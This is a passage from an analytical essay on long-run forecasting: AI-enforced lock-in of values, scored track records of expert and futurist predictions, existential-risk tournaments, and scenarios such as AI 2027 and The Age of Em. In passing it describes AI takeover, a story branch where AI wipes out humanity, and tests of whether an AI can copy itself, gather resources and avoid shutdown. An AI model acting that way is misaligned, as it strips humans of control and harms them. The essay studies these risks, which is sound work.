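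MacAskill lists past attempts to support the idea that rulers would try to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. These cases show how common the desire for control is, but only the first purge succeeded. Mary's ended at about the time she died.

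MacAskill's overall guess is that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the future turns out to be, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. Tarsney, by contrast, thought that preventing extinction was probably a more lasting achievement than reforming institutions or values, because later people can undo such reforms or achieve them for themselves. MacAskill replies that even extinction may not be final. He thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would rebuild civilisation on Earth if most other mammals survived, and gives about even odds that aliens would settle this region of space if no one from Earth did. Together, these possibilities could reduce the value of preventing extinction by 75%.

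The figure for aliens deserves little weight, because Tarsney cites work in which plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Still, MacAskill is right that preventing an AI takeover would make little difference to whether the universe is inhabited, since the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future already believes that people can compare two inhabited futures and influence which one comes about.

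### Rivals, drift and shared flaws

The assumption that there will be no rivals needs the most support. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Finnveden and colleagues also mention Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated and rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Similarly, if two AI-run states feared each other, neither could safely stop improving its weapons or its AI, even if it wanted to keep everything the same.

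MacAskill suggests that rival states could build a treaty into all the AI systems that serve as their soldiers and police, or that defence could become so much easier than attack that borders stop moving. Such a treaty would require each side to inspect the other's AI well enough to trust it. He concedes that defenders' advantages have so far always been temporary.

Drift in an AI system's goals is harder to prevent than data corruption. The system has to learn in order to act, and if its goals, like a person's, are spread across many habits and intuitions, learning may change them. Resetting it helps only up to a point, because an AI judge restored from storage after 500 years has to learn about the world before it can rule on anything, and its decision may depend on who briefs it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would brief many copies in different ways and compare their answers. If the copies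 still disagreed, the institution could avoid the question, suppress the argument that caused the disagreement, or even halt philosophy and technology. Halting them might well keep the institution's values fixed, but a society that stops learning is worse at dealing with surprises and might still be on Earth when the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

People can still misread what they have stored perfectly. MacAskill compares consulting the original AI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. In 1791, less than four years after they had helped to draft it, Madison argued that Congress had no power to create a national bank, and Hamilton argued that it had. Their ghosts would presumably still disagree. A central judge could settle such disputes without making the institution less durable, but the institution would then preserve the judge's reading.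 It would also preserve any misunderstanding the engineers had of the founders at the outset, so the founders' choice could have lasting effects that they didn't want.

The most serious technical objection is about flaws that all the copies share. Majority voting protects against independent errors. But if there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a fault that hits all nine copies at once, the nine together will fail at least that often, and adding a thousand more copies will not lower that risk. Copies of one AI system have the same weaknesses, so a single new weapon or computer virus might defeat them all. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity, since a hack could do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised.

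### When history is a poor guide

The historical record suggests that deliberate arrangements rarely last more than a few centuries, while the engineering argument implies that some could last for millions of years. Part of the disagreement is about how to count causes of failure. The failure rates from different causes add up. If hardware faults would end an institution once in a trillion years, natural disasters once in a million and surprises once in a thousand, it will last about a thousand years on average, and better hardware will make almost no difference. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how to remove each known cause, but the record of past regimes includes the effects of every cause, even those that nobody had thought of.

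Removing one cause can also make little difference. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, so ending ageing would greatly help dictators. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because most would lose power in other ways.

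On the other side, every regime in the historical record relied on human staff. None could copy its most loyal official, read his thoughts or reset him to the day he took his oath, as a state might be able to do with AI officials. The average life of a constitution may therefore be no guide to how long AI-run states would last. MacAskill adds that a long period of change doesn't show that change will continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves for a while and then settles; he, Greaves and Thornley had earlier used a golf ball. That is a fair warning about extrapolation, but a roulette ball settles because the wheel has slots and friction, and it is disputed whether history has anything like them.

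People who disagree about the engineering argument can still draw similar conclusions. Suppose someone thinks the argument has only a 10% chance of being right about a particular institution, and that the institution's yearly chance of failing is one in a million if the argument is right and 1% if it is wrong. They should expect the institution to last about 100,000 years on average, even though it will probably be gone within a century. A 10% chance is far larger than the one-in-a-million possibilities that troubled Tarsney. It is a strong reason to take care over the few decisions that could create such an institution, including decisions to keep options open, but a much weaker reason to think that an ordinary law from the same decade will matter in the year 3000.

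## Forecasts by experts and panels, and how past ones turned out

People have been making forecasts for ten, twenty-five or fifty years ahead since at least the 1940s, and many of those dates have now passed, so we can check the results, as nobody alive will be able to do for a claim about the year 3000. The dates and probabilities that experts attach to AI deserve little attention if past forecasters did no better than chance. If they did well on some kinds of question, it matters whether questions about AI are among them.

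### Why old forecasts teach so little

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy tried to find out how accurate forecasts for ten or more years ahead had been, because the organisation wanted to know how far to trust them when making grants. He looked for studies that had scored large collections of such forecasts and commissioned a new one, but concluded that he could learn very little from any of these studies.

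Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" to be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. They were right if wide access means thousands of people, but much too early if it means billions. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is far easier to judge (the true figure was about 6.1 billion). Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Researchers scoring a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 could find counts only for other years, so they had to guess.

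Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. As *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains, a perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 1. If two people each get half their predictions right, the one who said 50% every time scores 0.25 and the one who said 90% every time scores 0.41, which is worse, but we can't tell them apart if they never stated their probabilities.

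Forecasters can also build up a good record by making easy predictions, so a score means little without a comparison, such as what a simple extension of past trends would have predicted. Old studies seldom allow such a comparison. Their participants also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, no one who wrote or funded even the best-known studies ever went back to check the results.

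None of this is evidence that long-range forecasting fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of predictions from political experts, once wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser points out that Tetlock's published results at the time included only a few ten-year forecasts, and that the decline was smaller than he had expected from the quotation. People still often repeat it as if Tetlock had shown that nobody can forecast further ahead.

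In a later project, Tetlock identified "superforecasters", the roughly 2% of volunteers with the best records on questions that mostly closed within six months. They were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance a year ahead. This suggests skilled forecasters' accuracy may decline slowly as they look further ahead, but it doesn't show how accurate they would be over twenty-five years.

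### Grading the futurists

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky took a simpler approach and asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions, so they were a fairer sample than people remembered for a lucky prediction. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction. The table covers predictions for 30 or more years ahead, and its last column includes only those Arb rated difficult.

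| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Right, counting them as wrong | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that people would still be looking for a cure.

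Karnofsky judges the three writers' forecasts mediocre overall, but far from hopeless. He thinks the writers were mostly guessing, whereas people who forecast AI have spent thousands of hours on evidence and objections. He argues that even if today's forecasters are only as good as Asimov, their claim is large enough to deserve serious attention.

Other graders have been much harsher. Karnofsky cites two assessments of a long list of predictions made in 1999 by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to accelerate without limit. In the first, about as many of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were at least weakly false. In the second, which covered predictions for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls this record between mediocre and fine. Kurzweil's associate Peter Diamandis has claimed that Kurzweil is right 86%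 of the time, but a strict reading of the list Diamandis relied on gives 4 correct predictions out of 59, or 7%. A similar reading of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions gives 3%.

Graders can differ this much without disagreeing about any fact. A strict grader reads predictions literally and marks one wrong if it was ten years early or only half came true. Asimov's score is 44% or 35%, depending on how doubtful cases are treated. Graders also disagree about what counts as a prediction. One statement that Arb marked as right says only that people "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity, and a strict grader would discard it because nothing could have proved it wrong. The samples differ too, and professional futurists have more reason to be outlandish than novelists writing the occasional essay.

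Strict grading suits someone who wants to bet on a particular date. A phone company in 1990 might reasonably have preferred lenient grading, since a forecast of pocket computers could still have been very valuable even if it was off by eight years. Neither method properly accounts for how difficult the predictions were. A 45% hit rate is remarkable if each prediction had a 5% chance of coming true, but not if each had an even chance. Arb did rate difficulty, but its raters already knew the outcomes, and hindsight makes correct predictions look obvious.

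An assessment of *The Year 2000*, a famous book of forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967, also found that about 45% of the forecasts were correct. Muehlhauser read them as claims made with 90% to 95% confidence. At 90%, that hit rate gives a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Karnofsky answers that being overconfident is a different fault from having nothing useful to say. He is right, but either fault will harm a government that relies on the forecasts.

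*Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, formed from reading many old technology predictions, that futurists are much better at saying what will be feasible than when it will arrive, and that they have little ability to foresee how it will change society. The impression is not based on a count. If it is correct, it is a problem for anyone thinking about the long run, because who holds power and what people value are social consequences of technology.

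### Which countries would get the bomb

Much better evidence comes from probability forecasts on questions with fairly clear answers, which researchers waited 25 years to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored a set of these in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Tetlock had collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, as a sideline to his main research.

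He asked how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to set off at least one nuclear test explosion and then declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether various borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The participants were all highly educated. They counted as specialists in nuclear weapons or border disputes if their careers had centred on that subject, and otherwise as generalists. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%.

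India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Across both rounds, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions over 25 years, and for 9 of the 40 border questions. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for the 25-year forecasts.

| 25-year forecasts | Specialists | Generalists | Always giving the true average rate | Always saying "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
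| Nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The third comparison is demanding because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the true average rate. Specialists and generalists both beat it, but the specialists beat the generalists only on nuclear weapons.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measured the same forecasts in another way. ("Meliorism" is their name for the view that people can get better at long-range forecasting, at least on some topics.) It used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about something that happened gave a higher probability than a randomly chosen forecast about something that didn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

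The name comes from a graph. If every forecast at or above 30% had counted as a warning, the nuclear specialists' five-year forecasts would have produced warnings for 82% of the countries that went on to test weapons, and false alarms for 4% of those that did not. Plotting those two percentages for every possible threshold produces the curve.

The nuclear specialists' AUC barely fell, from 0.98 on five-year forecasts to 0.97 on 25-year forecasts, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

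The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Someone who gave 2% to every country that later built a bomb and 1% to every other country would get a perfect AUC but a terrible Brier score. The specialists did well on both measures because they gave higher chances than generalists to countries that later built a bomb and lower chances to those that didn't. On average, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea chances of 71% to 75%, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%. They gave Taiwan 1% and Saudi Arabia 6%, while generalists gave them 7% and 14%.

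The commentator Etel Solingen suggests that the generalists relied too much on one theory, that threatened countries arm themselves if they can. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might get nuclear weapons. The specialists apparently also considered sanctions and domestic politics, which held many of those countries back.

### An easy examination

Tetlock and colleagues admit that they were giving forecasters "a sporting chance" by choosing subjects that change slowly, where between 5% and 25% of cases would change in 25 years. Slow change helps forecasters because they can do well by expecting most things to stay the same, and because the causes at work in the first year, such as a weapons programme or a hostile neighbour, are likely to still be there in the twentieth.

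Easy cases also push up the AUC. Suppose that three of the 21 candidate countries will build a bomb. A forecaster knows that 14 of the others, such as Sweden and Argentina, will not, but can only guess among the remaining seven. Her AUC is (14 + 4 × 0.5)/18, or 0.89, which is what the generalists scored. The generalists could therefore have reached their score without being able to tell which of the serious suspects would build a bomb. The specialists' 0.97 is harder to explain this way, and they still outperformed the generalists when the researchers looked only at the difficult countries.

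The lead still depends on very few events, since three countries account for all five positive answers. Only 4 of the forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, but someone who was right about Pakistan for one period was probably right for the others, so the result looks more secure than it is.

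Expertise helped people forecast which countries would build nuclear bombs, but not which borders would change. Daniel Treisman, another commentator, thinks expertise is most useful when causes are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. A country needs certain materials, engineers and political reasons to build a bomb, and a specialist can check each of them. A border can move because of a referendum, a civil war or a neighbour's ambition, and few people know enough about Sudan, Serbia and Ethiopia to judge all three. By the same reasoning, experts may be able to forecast which countries will have enough chips and electricity to train advanced AI in ten years. Forecasting who will govern those countries afterwards is much more like forecasting border changes, so expertise may help less.

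Tetlock and colleagues also extended the curves beyond their data. On borders, forecasters' errors would grow until, after a little over 50 years, they did no better than someone who answered 50% to every question, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after a century. But always answering 50% is very easy to beat when most things don't change. In the nuclear forecasts over 25 years, always predicting "no change" had an error score of 0.12, against 0.25 for always answering 50%.

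### Adding up small risks

In 1997 Tetlock also asked about nuclear war. Yearly risks compound as they do in Tarsney's model, so a 1% risk each year becomes a 63% risk over a century, and people tend to underestimate how fast the total grows. The table shows the yearly risk implied by each group's answers.

| Horizon | Specialists' average | Implied yearly risk | Generalists' average | Implied yearly risk |
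|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists' answers fit a roughly constant yearly risk, while the generalists' answers imply that the yearly risk will fall by more than half. The generalists may have believed it would fall that much, and averaging the answers of people who disagree produces some of the fall by itself. But many of them probably settled on a number for the first ten years and then didn't raise it enough for the longer period.

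No nuclear war happened in those 25 years, so the specialists scored better here too. Had one broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the generalists, at 0.85 against 0.73. History runs only once, so nobody knows whether the specialists judged the danger correctly or the world was lucky. For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters far more heavily when something they considered nearly impossible happens.

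### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, applied these methods to human survival in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later argued with the other group and revised their answers. Most spent dozens of hours on it.

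The institute published these median forecasts for 2100. Here, "catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
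| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The two groups disagreed most about long-run threats from AI.

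Accuracy scores won't settle whether the experts or the superforecasters are right about the risk of AI extinction. If humanity is still here in 2100, the median expert's Brier score will be 0.0009 and the median superforecaster's 0.00001, which is no meaningful difference. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. The organisers also couldn't offer a useful prize for accuracy about 2100, so for the distant questions they rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say. This gave participants a reason to think hard, but more about other people's opinions than about the future.

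Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on questions that closed within months. Experts know more about the dangers, but people who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to become experts in AI risk. Tetlock's older data give some support to trusting either group, since specialists did better on nuclear weapons but no better on borders. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating future biological risks, but adds that this does not make the forecasts correct.

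Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been settled, and on one of them both the superforecasters and the experts badly underestimated AI. The question was when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That happened in July 2025. The institute reported that year that superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and experts 8.6%.

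That should change estimates of extinction risk only slightly. A reader who began by trusting the two groups equally should now put about 79% of her trust in the experts, because they gave the event 3.7 times as much probability as the other group did. Applying the same weights to AI extinction raises her estimate from 1.7% to about 2.4%. Even this increase is probably too large, because someone can be right about mathematics competitions and wrong about whether AI will kill people. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their forecasts of long-run risk.

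### Why argument changed so little

Karger and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to hold on to a view when events won't soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. These results are consistent with that explanation, but also with a sincere belief that the danger will come later.

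In 2023 Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute studied the disagreement further by having eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics read, argue and revise their forecasts for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By then each group knew the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain much of the gap.

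The researchers then searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' views closer together. The best they found was whether independent evaluators would show that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, in expectation, close only about 5% of the gap. The two groups largely agreed that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important work before 2100, and disagreed mostly about what would happen after that and how quickly.

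When the researchers asked about the next thousand years, the two groups' forecasts were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the worried group 40%. Even the sceptics' figure is high enough for AI to matter to the long-run future, though a government deciding what to do this decade might still need to know which group is right about 2100.

### Asking AI researchers for dates

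The largest surveys ask people who build AI when it will reach some level of ability. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

Some respondents answered a different version of the question, about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answer was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The researchers evidently had no settled view, so their dates are weak evidence about the timing of AI. However, the large shift towards earlier dates in a single year shows that recent progress had surprised them.

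We can also learn little about AI's consequences from forecasts of when it will arrive. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of more than 300 experts, and asked them how important AI would be by 2040. They gave a 32% chance that it would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, which comes close to the definition of transformative AI. But two people could agree on that probability and still disagree about whether AI would lead to widespread freedom or to a handful of companies controlling everything.

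### AI systems as forecasters

If AI systems can forecast better than people, they could remove some of these difficulties. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters still led on its test of short-range questions, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. A model can also answer thousands of related questions in an afternoon, so researchers could check whether its answers for 10, 25 and 100 years are consistent.

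Testing a model's long-range forecasts is much harder. Researchers can't fairly ask a current model to forecast the spread of nuclear weapons from 1988, because its training data includes what happened. They can avoid this by asking only about events after the model's training ended, but then they must wait 25 years to check a 25-year forecast, as Tetlock did, and by then the model will be long out of date. They could instead train a model only on text from before 1988 and give it Tetlock's original questions. This would be a fair test if no later text slipped in, but the model would have far less to learn from than current ones.

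Researchers also cannot assume that AI will make forecasts more varied. In Tetlock's data, averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most for forecasts 25 years ahead, because their errors partly cancelled out. Averaging copies of one model adds little, because they share its flaws. If officials in every country consult the same few models, they could all miss the same thing, which could be worse than relying on experts who disagree.

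The more immediate benefit of AI forecasting may be conditional forecasts. Paul Poast, a political scientist who commented on Tetlock's work, points out that a policymaker gains little from hearing that Iran has a 30% chance of getting the bomb. She wants to know how much that chance would change if she tightened or lifted sanctions. There are far too many combinations of policies and outcomes for a human panel to forecast, but an AI system could work through them quickly. Its answers would still be hard to verify, since policymakers can only try one of the policies.

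### What forecasters are not asked

Tournaments and surveys focus on dates, deaths and technical milestones because questions about these have clear answers. An expert who gives a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 hasn't said what the world would be like in the other 94% of cases. Those could include a world of free countries, a single permanent dictatorship, and a society in which digital minds have no rights. For someone who cares about lock-in, the differences between these outcomes matter as much as survival.

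Forecasters could ask more about institutions. A question such as "Will the world's largest economy hold a contested national election between 2090 and 2100?" is no vaguer than the ones about borders. Questions about values are harder, because the words in them may change meaning. Nobody in 1900 could have written a good question about how people in 2000 would treat the environment. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that even the wording of the nuclear question was open to dispute, because India had exploded a bomb in 1974 without officially declaring itself a nuclear power.

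Forecasters can get around vague wording by predicting what a named panel of judges will decide, a method Muehlhauser describes. This can work over a few years, when everyone knows and trusts the judges. Over a century, it fails in the cases that matter most. For example, if a dictatorship takes over in 2060 and appoints the panel, the judges in 2100 will probably rule that the country is free.

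## Scenarios that run forward from the present

A scenario writer usually starts from the present and works out what each event would lead to. A forecaster, by contrast, can put a probability on extinction without saying what would cause it or who could have prevented it. A scenario can be useful even if it never happens, because planners can check whether their plans would work if it did.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

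Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND in the 1950s and took the word "scenario" from film-making. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so military planners had no record to extrapolate from. Kahn imagined how such a war might start and spread. In *On Escalation* (1965), he described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to uncontrolled nuclear war. Leaders could climb the ladder, stop on a rung or climb back down.

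The oil company Shell began using scenarios around 1970. Its planner Pierre Wack later wrote that the first ones were little use to managers because they only described uncertainties everyone already knew about. He then tried to separate what was still open from what was already bound to happen. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can be sure of a flood within days. Wack thought a rise in oil prices was similarly predictable. Demand was growing fast, and some exporters already earned more than they could spend, so they had little reason to pump more.

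Shell's scenario team told the company's managers that oil would stay cheap and plentiful only if three "miracles" happened together. Companies would have to make huge new discoveries, exporters would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. The price of oil roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974.

This became the standard success story of scenario planning, although the account comes mainly from the planners, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without them. Wack's work was also closer to forecasting than most scenario work is today. He argued that the future Shell's managers were counting on was very unlikely, rather than staying neutral between several futures.

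### Choosing the axes

Many planners now write a set of contrasting futures. They list the forces that could affect their organisation, then pick the two that seem most important and most uncertain. Each force becomes an axis with two ends, and crossing the axes gives four possible futures. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, helped popularise this approach.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is a recent example. It has five core scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research leads to rapid progress or AI settles into narrower products, and in whether one dominant actor develops advanced AI or many compete.

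The choice of axes matters because writers may leave out any question that isn't on an axis, or answer it the same way in every scenario. For example, neither of the Centre's axes concerns the moral status of AI systems. The axes may also be related. If rapid progress turns a small lead into a large one, a world of rapid progress and many equal competitors is less likely than the other three, but a diagram with four equal boxes doesn't show this.

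In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science built scenarios from five uncertainties instead of two: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. Two outcomes for each would give 32 combinations. The office chose five and described the world of 2030 in each. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", firms deploy capable but narrow systems and the public turns against them. In "AI Disappoints", progress is modest and investors look elsewhere. The OECD's scenarios also stop at 2030. In them, AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates.

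Such sets of scenarios help an official who wants a policy that works in more than one future. A retraining programme that makes sense only if AI disrupts the workforce is riskier than collecting better employment statistics, which would help in every case. But the government office did not present its scenarios as predictions, and an official with a limited budget needs at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each possibility.

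### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one story in great detail. The team drew on Daniel Kokotajlo's experience working at OpenAI, on extrapolated trends, and on wargames in which participants play the governments and companies involved. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process.

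In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and uses AI to automate its programming and then its research. It goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. The story then splits into two branches. In one, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and humans keep control of AI, though that control rests with very few people. The team added the second branch later to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point.

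Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the team, explains in the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed. He accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thinks specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each is unlikely.

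### How the story has fared

The team has graded the story as its dates have passed. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the story's pace. The table includes some results from that grading and from a second one in August.

| Subject | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
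| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese models' lag behind the best American ones, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | yes | no sign of it |

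The 65% figure is an average over categories, which the team used because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%. Progress on the length of coding tasks was at either 66% or 104% of the story's pace, depending on whether one uses the graph originally published with the story, which contained an error, or a corrected one. At 65% of the story's pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029.

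In July the team gave a preliminary estimate that AI was progressing at about 75% of the story's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then put the figure at roughly 70% to 90%. AI progress had not necessarily sped up by that much since February, because the August grading left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had fallen short. Progress at 75% of the story's pace would bring fully automated coding in mid-2027.

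Kokotajlo treats this as a forecasting method. He writes a detailed story, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track, and then moves his predicted dates earlier or later. The method works only if the story has the right events in the right order and only the timing is wrong. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the story's chapter on early 2026, about automated coding, as very accurate, but calls the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss. In that chapter, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritises acquiring chips. If the government chooses a different policy, moving the dates won't correct the forecast.

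A scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 has a similar record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors on the later story, praises its accuracy but lists some misses. American limits on chip exports to China and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, years earlier than he had predicted. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came. The later story's largest error in the August grading was also about society. It predicted that public attention to AI would increase, but one survey found no increase, though the team suspects the survey was a poor measure. Two scenarios by overlapping authors are a small sample, but they fit the impression that futurists foresee technology better than its effects on society.

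The evaluators at METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the story does not reach until five months later. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now all expect AI to outperform the best human researchers at AI research in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

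A surprise this large could mean that the world has changed or that the estimate is wrong. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence before publication. Outsiders therefore can't check it. In February, AI's contribution to research speed was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. It could jump from well behind to well ahead within nine months during an intelligence explosion, but we would also expect such a jump if nobody could measure the quantity well.

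Other evidence points the opposite way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the story with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. He finds that the story greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap widened between June and October. Both findings could be partly right, since METR's estimate concerns scores on well-defined tests and Naam's evidence concerns messier work. But it is hard to argue that the story is simply on schedule.

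None of these grades is good evidence about the endings. Many people expected AI companies' revenue to grow quickly, including people who think the risk of extinction is tiny, so a correct guess about revenue in 2025 is very weak evidence about the size of that risk.

### A world of copied workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that brain emulation becomes possible. Engineers can scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy, or "em", on a computer. Hanson then uses standard economics and social science to work out what kind of society would result. He describes its wages, cities, families and politics much as a textbook might describe an existing country, rather than telling a story about how emulation comes about.

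Ems are easy to copy, and most of Hanson's conclusions follow from that. If an em lawyer earns $50 an hour and her hardware costs $2 an hour, people can profit by running more copies of her until competition drives the wage down to about $2. Ordinary humans can't live on such wages, so they may starve unless they own shares or land, which may make them rich. Employers copy only the most productive people, so most ems descend from a few hundred humans. Many ems run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and the economy doubles roughly every month.

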